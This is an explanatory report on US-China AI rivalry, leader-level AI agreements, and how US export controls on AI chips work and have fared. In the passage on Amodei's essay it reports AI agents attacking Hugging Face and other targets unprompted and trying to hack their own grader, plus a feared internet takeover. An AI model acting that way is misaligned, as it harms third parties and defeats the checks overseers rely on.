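The warning is still reasonable when applied to rules that slow research in only one country. Amodei told ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. The critics' remedy also depends on China, because if American companies became more careful and Chinese companies did not, a careless developer could reach dangerous capabilities first. Rendall and colleagues therefore recommend steps that do not require giving up a lead, such as publishing safety methods for rivals to use. No country benefits when a rival loses control of its most dangerous technology, and during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons.

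### Is China racing for the same thing?

China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI and the language its officials use show that it wants to compete, which counts against the idea that Americans invented the rivalry. Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts only the narrower idea that China is trying to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world.

China's published plans suggest a different priority, the adoption of AI. The main numerical targets in the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 are for the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than the state. DeepSeek's founder has said his goal is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In September 2025 the head of Alibaba described a path to superintelligence. His company had already promised to spend 380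 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

Spending is harder to interpret. The largest American technology companies spend about seven times as much on capital investment as the largest Chinese ones, which suggests that China is not running an all-out race. But Chinese companies cannot legally buy the best American chips, and they might spend much more if they could.

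China's chip purchases are more revealing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it wants to build up its own chip industry (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A government that expected superintelligence within a year or two, and wanted it first, would presumably buy every chip it could. China seems willing to move more slowly now to become independent later, which fits a long competition better than a sprint. However, Bessent has reason to play down the importance of American chip sales.

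American policy does not look like an all-out race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government determined to win at any cost would not have let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. They also see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. But this does not rule out a secret Chinese project, and a government can change its aims faster than it can build data centres. The available evidence supports treating China as a serious competitor in AI, but gives much less support to claims that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence regardless of the risks.

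### Can the United States keep a lead and slow down?

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They wanted governments to be able to slow the use of AI to build better AI, but did not ask for an immediate halt. The letter is good evidence that worry about the speed of AI development extends well beyond the companies' critics, since its signatories work on the technology and many of them probably own shares in the companies.

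The Institute for Progress cites the letter in *23 low-regret recommendations*, a set of policy proposals that tries to combine the two stories. One recommendation is to use talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. The set also covers competition, and the version on the economics blog Noahpinion, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommends extending the American lead "to buy more time to manage risks".

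Amodei took a similar position in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked. The agents also tried to hack the system grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

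Amodei wants developers in democracies to agree on limits before their governments approach authoritarian states. Such an agreement would address the problem that an American company's closest rival is usually another American company. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support, and that OpenAI said it would also admit independent evaluators.

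But Amodei sets a limit. As Bauschard explains, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead and start working at half speed, while Chinese companies carry on as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 14 months. In that time the Americans make seven months of progress, which gives them seven extra months for safety work. Slowing down by more or less would change how long the lead lasts, but they would still gain seven months.

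Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but the United States leads by seven months. It may have somewhat more time to spare than that, because American companies keep their best models in-house for a while, and Chinese developers who copy American models would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. Even so, the United States would probably need either a much longer lead or China's cooperation to gain a full year.

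Amodei wants both. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports protecting the lead through restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better security against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. These would increase Δ in the race model, but they may also increase e. Alberto reports that China's *Global Times* has already described his proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, and Bauschard warns that a very large American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. The plan could still work if China came to fear an AI accident more than an American advantage. But a smaller lead might give everyone more time than a larger one if it left China willing to negotiate.

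Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, where Amodei warns that AI may escape human control yet expects Chinese AI to obey the Chinese state. This criticism is only partly fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei first says that Chinese projects would risk losing control, then that they could dominate democracies if they avoided it.

Kumari reports that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because he wants to stay ahead of China. This supports the critics more than it supports Aschenbrenner. The United States has the lead that was supposed to allow caution, but its president treats that lead as a reason not to slow down. Companies have been more willing to use the lead to be cautious. Anthropic, for instance, first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, which would have been harder if a Chinese company had been about to release an equally capable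 model.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

Rivalry has not stopped the United States and China from talking about AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was narrow, but it appeared in both governments' official summaries, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

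Trump and Xi went further when they met in Washington in September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel through which each country could tell the other about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both. If one country's AI system attacked the other's networks without orders, the first government could use the channel to explain before the second retaliated. The channel would not slow AI development. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump said before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi instead spoke about keeping AI under human control.

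The two governments' accounts differed on what to call AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. The difference is trivial in itself, but it is a reason to check American accounts of what Xi accepted against Chinese ones.

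That caution applies to the most important claim from their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's claim but much less specific.

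*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He added that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Nobody has said publicly what the guardrails are.

| Subject | American position | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control nuclear use (2024) | Official statement | Official summary agrees |
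| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Official fact sheet | Foreign Ministry confirms both |
| The term "super intelligence" (September 2026) | Fact sheet says both leaders agreed | Ministry "respects" the American term |
| Humans involved in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent, in an interview | Xi calls for human control of AI in general |
| Joint guardrails (November 2026) | Trump, in spoken remarks | Xi calls for coordination on safety risks |

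Even if China confirms Bessent's account, the agreement may change little. He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". American officers already approve the strikes that Maven helps them plan, so the United States could keep that promise without changing anything. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions people must make. Both armed forces have reasons to hurry. China's military wants AI to help it act faster than an enemy, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September.

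Bessent insists that cooperation on safety and competition for the lead are separate matters. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the meeting went ahead, so pressure on China has not so far ended the talks. But the talks have not yet shown how much either side would give up. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Agreeing on tests would require little of either country, but an agreement to limit the speed of development would require each to let the other check what its companies were doing.

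The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The clearest sign of progress would be both governments publishing a written version of the November promises.

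## How do US export controls on AI chips work?

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending a listed product to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules for AI chips and issues the licences, after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy. The effect of a licence requirement depends on how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse nearly all applications, under a "presumption of approval" they grant nearly all, and under "case-by-case review" they judge each on its merits.

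### Countries, companies and goods made abroad

BIS sorts countries into groups. Group A:5 contains close partners such as Japan and Germany, while group D:5 contains the 20 or so countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

Since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operates. Without this rule, a Chinese firm could buy chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS restated the requirement in May 2026 because its decision not to enforce a later rule had left the requirement unclear, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered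 Entities* (2026).

The Entity List names companies and institutions that exporters may not supply without a licence, and licence applications usually face a presumption of denial. A committee from several departments can add names by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove them, according to BIS. On 23 November 2026 BIS added seven companies in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A listed company can avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS tried to stop this in September 2025 by extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, but the government has suspended that rule until 10 January 2027, according to Policy Risk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025).

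Many of Nvidia's chips go from Taiwan to buyers without entering the United States. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* points out that the rule can apply to a product that contains nothing American and never passes through the United States. Every leading chip factory uses American tools, so the rule covers nearly all advanced AI chips. The rule also affects ordinary companies. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for sending Huawei foreign-made sensors and car software worth about $72 million without a licence, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

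### Total processing performance

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers processed

Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, but they are twice as long, so the TPP is practically the same. Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high, which assume that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip, but TPP is calculated from the speeds without skipping.

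A data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, so the H100's is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19. Without the density test, a buyer could get the same computing power from several small chips that each stayed below 4,800.

| Chip | TPP | Sales to China, December 2026 |
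|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Licence required because of its fast memory |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 15,832 | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia GB200 | about 40,000 | Presumption of denial |

BIS measures a whole data centre by adding up the total processing performance (TPP) of its chips. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12 million. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as about 750 of either chip. With GB200s, the limit would be 300 chips, or about four server racks.

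That is a low limit. Training a frontier model on 750 H100s would take more than ten years, although the same chips could answer about 130 million chatbot messages a day.

### The chip rules from 2022 to 2025

| Date | Step | Reason the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest AI chips sent to China | China's military modernisation |
| October 2023 | More types of chip and 43 countries | Closing loopholes; AI's use in weapons and surveillance |
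| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licences worldwide | Spreading AI to trusted users while keeping it from rivals |
| April 2025 | Licence for Nvidia's H20 | Risk of use in Chinese supercomputers |
| May 2025 | No enforcement of the Diffusion Rule | Burdens on American companies and harm to diplomacy |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Keeping Chinese developers on American technology |
| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed for a 25 percent payment | Strengthening the "American technology ecosystem" |

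Nvidia repeatedly designed chips to fit just inside the limits. The 2022 rule covered chips that were both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800, an A100 with slower links. A year later BIS replaced the link-speed criterion with performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. Nvidia then released the H20, which kept its TPP just low enough to comply. Its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running trained models.

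The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week, extended chip export controls well beyond China. It let 18 close allies buy chips almost freely, barred sales to arms-embargoed countries and set quotas for everyone else. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that the European Commission objected to the "second-tier status" the rule gave some EU members. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply.

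The government's treatment of the H20 changed even faster. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August it agreed to take 15 percent of the revenue. In December Donald Trump allowed sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's total processing performance, in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

In January 2026, BIS carried out the H200 decision by moving chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. These limits are just high enough to include AMD's MI325X. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps a seller's shipments of a product to China at half the amount it has shipped to American customers. Buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent US laboratory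 must test the chips.

The testing requirement also lets the government collect its 25 percent charge. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips from Taiwan have to enter the country to reach the laboratory. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026) explains that the government collects the charge at that point, as an import tariff.

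By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia has since halted its H200 sales to China.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

Until November, Chinese companies could often rent remote access to chips that US export controls barred them from buying. BIS had long advised that selling computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, controls the hardware based on who will use it, including remotely.

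Anyone sending advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre in any foreign country now needs a licence if they know that the site will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. BIS will review applications case by case. If a data centre in Malaysia has 5,000 H200s and wants to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai, the supplier needs a licence because those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million.

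The data centre's operator may need a licence too. If it finds its Shanghai customer only after the chips have arrived, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator must apply even if someone else imported the chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Spreading the 1,000 chips over several sites does not avoid the requirement if the sites work as one system. Using a middleman does not avoid it either, because the rule also covers customers from other countries that train models for Chinese companies or supply models to them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

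Exporters have to ask a data centre who owns and controls its customers. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. The sole exception is for computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software a shop or social network uses to suggest products or videos. Even then, the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

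Chinese companies still have ways to rent chips. A company could rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected data centres. This would work for answering users' questions, but poorly for training a large model, which requires the chips to exchange data constantly. An older rule limits this by requiring a licence for any amount of compute if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's total. The new licence applies only to hardware sent abroad, so it does not appear to cover chips that a Chinese company rents inside the United States.

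The rule also requires a licence for all advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion to forbidden buyers especially likely. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports on what they shipped and to whom. The exemption does not cover the rule on Chinese customers. An American cloud company could import chips for the Malaysian data centre without a licence, but would still need one to rent 1,000 of them to the company in Shanghai.

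Another part of the rule is meant to stop forbidden buyers from ordering chips through a front company. Chip factories now need a licence to ship an advanced AI chip unless BIS recognises the chip's designer as "approved" or "authorised". Designers from Taiwan and most American allies can qualify as authorised, but Israeli designers cannot, so those without individual approval face immediate disruption.

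The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the government stopped enforcing it. The repeal ends the country tiers and the first American export control on model weights.

The new rule was to take effect on publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which Holland & Knight date to 19 November. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, says it took effect immediately, on 16 November. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau have 90 days from publication, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

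BIS's power to issue the rule is less certain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass a law giving it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. Congress has not passed such a law. BIS also said, unusually, that it had issued the rule "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

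### Deny the technology or sell it widely?

These reversals reflect two theories of what chip controls should do. One is the denial theory, that China cannot build the best AI without American chips, so the United States should withhold them. BIS gave this reason in 2023, writing that China wanted the chips to help it surpass American military capabilities (quoted in Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Issues New Export Controls on Semiconductors*, 2023). The 2022 and 2023 rules, the H20 ban and the limits on renting all follow from the denial theory.

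Under the dependence theory, the United States should sell widely so that foreign developers build their software around American chips and find it expensive to switch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made this argument when H20 sales resumed, telling CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The H200 decision and the end of the Diffusion Rule's quotas follow from the same theory.

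Chip companies add that foreign sales pay for research. SIA (2024), the American chip industry's trade association, reports that overseas markets account for more than 80 percent of US semiconductor sales. That figure covers every kind of chip, and the argument is weaker for AI chips because most AI compute is in the United States.

The two theories differ most on China. Selling chips there creates dependence only if Chinese companies are free to keep buying, and Beijing wants them to use Chinese chips. Dependence gives Washington influence only if it is willing to stop sales, and whenever it does, other buyers have a reason to seek other suppliers. But denying China chips gives Huawei a protected home market, and its sales there help pay for better chips.

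The theories are easier to combine elsewhere. BIS described the November rule as protecting sensitive technology while promoting the "global adoption of American technology". Each check makes American chips harder to buy, but Huawei makes too few chips for many foreign data centres to switch soon.

The 25 percent payment does not fit either theory. It does not reduce any danger the H200 poses to American security, and if the aim is to keep Chinese developers on American chips, charging extra for those chips makes Huawei's more attractive.

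### Would a test based on democracy give the same results?

The main tests in US export controls on AI chips are whether a country is under an arms embargo, where a company has its headquarters, how powerful the chips are, what the buyer will use them for and whether somebody might pass them on. Whether a country is a democracy is not one of them, so the results can be very different from those of a democracy test.

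| Buyer | Current rules | Democracy test |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | No licence for approved companies; presumption of approval for most others | Restricted |
| Brazil and Indonesia | Licence unless the buyer is American-owned | Free to buy |
| Israeli chip designers | Cannot qualify as "authorised" | Probably able to qualify |
| China | Licence for advanced chips, with the best ones barred | Restricted |

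The UAE is an autocracy, yet in July 2026 BIS moved it into group A:5. BIS cited the country's military partnership with the United States, including its support in the war with Iran, and its commitment to prevent diversion. BIS (2026) says it removed Cambodia, another autocracy, from group D:5 in February because Washington had lifted its arms embargo on the country.

The Entity List comes closest to a test of political values. In 2019 the Commerce Department added Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies for their part in the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and since 2023 the regulations have explicitly made human rights abuses a reason for listing. But listing depends on what a particular buyer does, so it would not stop an autocracy from buying chips for a bank or a hospital, and it could apply to a company in a democracy.

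The existing tests make more sense than a democracy test would for keeping chips out of China, because a smuggler in Jakarta can send a server to Shenzhen whether or not Indonesia holds free elections. If the aim were to stop governments from using AI for repression, the UAE's political system and its treatment of its citizens would matter far more than they do now.

### Bills before Congress

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will take control in January. Before then, the outgoing Republican-led Congress may pass three chip bills as part of the annual defence bill. One of them, the Match Act, concerns chipmaking equipment sold by allies. The table shows the other two and a separate bill on remote access that BIS had wanted.

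| Bill | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of the best chips to China and limits remote access | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires tracking of advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department require licences for remote access | Passed by the House, not by the Senate |

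The AI Overwatch Act began as a way for Congress to review individual licences. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the Commerce Department would have had to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain sales, and Congress could then have blocked them with a joint resolution. Because a president can veto such a resolution, Congress would often have needed two-thirds of both houses to block a sale.

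The newer version restricts sales directly. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that it would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent. Either way, a later president could not lift it as easily as Trump lifted the restrictions on the H200. The provisions on remote access would also give the November rule a stronger legal basis.

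The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking where chips are or checking a buyer's inventory. One way to locate a chip is to time its reply to a signal. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip in Beijing needs at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply in 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is much closer to Singapore than Beijing is. Nvidia and other companies used to say that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to install software that can report where its chips are.

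Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval the chip bills needed, gave it on 3 December. Both houses still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century, and Trump has to sign it. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had worked with lawmakers on the chip bills but had not endorsed them. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. If that happened again, supporters could try again in the new Congress, where the likely Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, backs the restrictions.

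## Have export controls held China back?

US export controls have left China with far fewer advanced AI chips than its companies want. They have done less to slow the progress of Chinese models, and have probably made little difference to the Chinese military, which can do a lot with a few hundred chips. Whether the controls have succeeded depends on whether they were meant to limit China's compute, weaken its models, slow its military use of AI or gain time for the United States.

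Any verdict on the controls relies on a guess about how China would have developed without them. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it exported no AI chips to China and smuggling stopped. If it let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, that advantage would shrink to less than four times. The second figure is plausible only if Chinese companies bought B30As in enormous numbers, which looks less likely now that Beijing has turned away weaker American chips.

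### How many AI chips does China make?

Published estimates of China's AI chip output look inconsistent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect China to produce 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing power as American chip companies in 2026, while CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's.

Most of the difference comes from CFR's assumptions, which are deliberately generous to Huawei. CFR assumes that Huawei will make two million AI chips in 2026, but the company's reported target for its main new chip, the Ascend 950PR, is 750,000. At that number, CFR's 4 percent would fall to about 1.5 percent. CFR also compares Huawei with Nvidia alone, which accounts for only about two-thirds of the computing capacity in use, so Huawei's total would be about 1 percent of the combined American total.

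| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | 2 million chips | Nvidia | 4% |
| CFR, adjusted to Huawei's target | 750,000 chips | Nvidia | about 1.5% |
| The same, with other American designers | 750,000 chips | All American designers | about 1% |
| IFP | Equivalent of 62,000–160,000 Nvidia B300s | Equivalent of 6.89 million B300s | 1–2% |

The IFP figures in the last row come from David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The adjustments are rough because they assume Huawei's chips are equally powerful on average in each case and leave out smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon. Still, the estimates agree much more closely than they seem to. CFR expects Huawei's output to fall to 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027, even if Huawei doubles production to four million chips, because Nvidia is growing faster.

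China has between a seventh and a fifth as much compute as the United States, far more than its own factories could supply. American-designed chips make up most of the difference. Chinese companies bought some of them legally before the rules tightened, and smugglers brought in others.

### Why can't China make more?

Chinese factories lack the best machines for printing chips. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which makes Huawei's chips, uses older ones whose light has a longer wavelength. It has to expose the same layer several times to print the finest features. Each extra pass takes time, and a slight misalignment can ruin the chip. TSMC reached the 7-nanometre generation of chips in 2018. SMIC had planned to make hundreds of thousands of silicon wafers of these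 chips a month, but ICLE, an American law and economics centre, cites an estimate that the controls have held its output to the low tens of thousands.

The limit may be loosening. According to Jordamøn (2026), in *Two Can Play at That Game*, SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity this year and was running a pilot line for 5-nanometre chips. But SMIC's capacity is so small that doubling it would not close a gap this large, and TSMC is already making chips two generations ahead.

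Memory is the other constraint. The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, named memory as Huawei's main bottleneck, ahead of processors. Huawei had a stockpile of TSMC processors that it cannot legally replenish, but it needed memory to turn them into finished chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report* gives an estimate of only 200,000 to 300,000 high-end Huawei chips for 2025.

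Chinese executives have said that they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge", and dismissed the worry that importing them would slow China's own chip industry. These executives would like to buy from Nvidia, so they have a reason to stress the shortage.

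Their behaviour is more convincing. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba rushed to order the Huawei chips it ran on, according to *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard. DeepSeek warned its customers that capacity would stay tight until Huawei could ship more chips.

Some evidence suggests that China is not short of chips. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, sounded much more optimistic about chip supply when he met Xi Jinping in February 2025, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. But Ren had reason to sound optimistic, because he sells chips and was speaking to his head of state. Critics also point out that many Chinese data centres are partly idle, but there could still be a shortage if the idle chips are old, faulty or scattered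 over many small sites. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes domestic chips as divided among many developers and prone to defects, both of which make large training runs harder.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggled chips may account for about a third of the compute inside China. American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. In the largest case Anthropic mentions, prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Trade investigators told CNN that goods typically enter Singapore or Malaysia and then move on to China, sometimes through Thailand (*Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, Scripps News). Shell companies place the orders, and smugglers sometimes hide the chips inside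 other electronics.

Smuggling on this scale shows that enforcement is weak, but it is also evidence that the controls limit China's supply of chips. Sources told the Financial Times that restricted processors sell in China for several times their retail price. Buyers would not pay that if they could get enough good chips legally.

Chips rented abroad supply about a fifth of China's compute, and until the November 2026 rule, renting was easier than smuggling. ChinaTalk puts the rented share at a third when counting only clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. That third is roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor have 94 percent of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants.

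Several of China's best models seem to depend on chips that Chinese companies cannot legally buy. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that four Chinese developers used Blackwell chips for six leading models. The small gap between Chinese and American models is therefore poor evidence that China can do without American hardware.

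ChinaTalk estimates that every 10% of the rented compute that the November rule stops will put China's frontier compute a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. Stopping half of it would add five or six months to the US lead in compute, but less to its lead in models, because Chinese developers can also copy American models.

Much depends on how officials apply the exemption for recommendation software. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance needs many chips to recommend videos, and it also trains language models. An inspector cannot easily tell which of these a rack of chips is being used for.

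Official pressure can limit Chinese companies' access to chips even without a formal rule. In early November Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns. ByteDance and Alibaba tried another route, applying to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. These chips would provide nearly as much compute as all the large rented clusters combined, but the Commerce Department returned the applications without a decision.

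### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, is the best-known example of how hard it is to tell legal renting from smuggling. It began as an offshore unit of a Chinese gaming company. In 2023 Alice Huang, a Chinese executive, took it over and renamed it Megaspeed. By November 2025 it had brought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia, including 136,000 chips, according to customs records cited in Protos' *How Alice Huang helped Nvidia with Chinese export restrictions*. It rented much of this capacity to Chinese companies such as Alibaba, as the rules then allowed.

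American officials suspect that some of the chips were sent on to China in breach of the rules. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many were, according to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*. Indonesian police who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary reportedly found rows of server racks without processors. Reuters found records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang financed up to 764 AI servers in China, worth $270 million. HeadTopics' *US Commerce Department Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) notes that the records do not show whether those servers contained banned chips or how they entered the country.

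Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it has cooperated with American inspectors, that media reports about it lack verifiable evidence, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. Nvidia says its own inquiry found no diversion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, said in October 2026 that Nvidia had counted every chip at Megaspeed's sites, but a count shows only where chips are on the day of the inspection.

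| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; American and Singaporean officials inspect the company; the Justice Department then leads a criminal investigation |
| 29 October 2026 | The New York Times reports that US officials believe Alice Huang passed information to Beijing |
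| 8 November 2026 | Jensen Huang admits to an affair |
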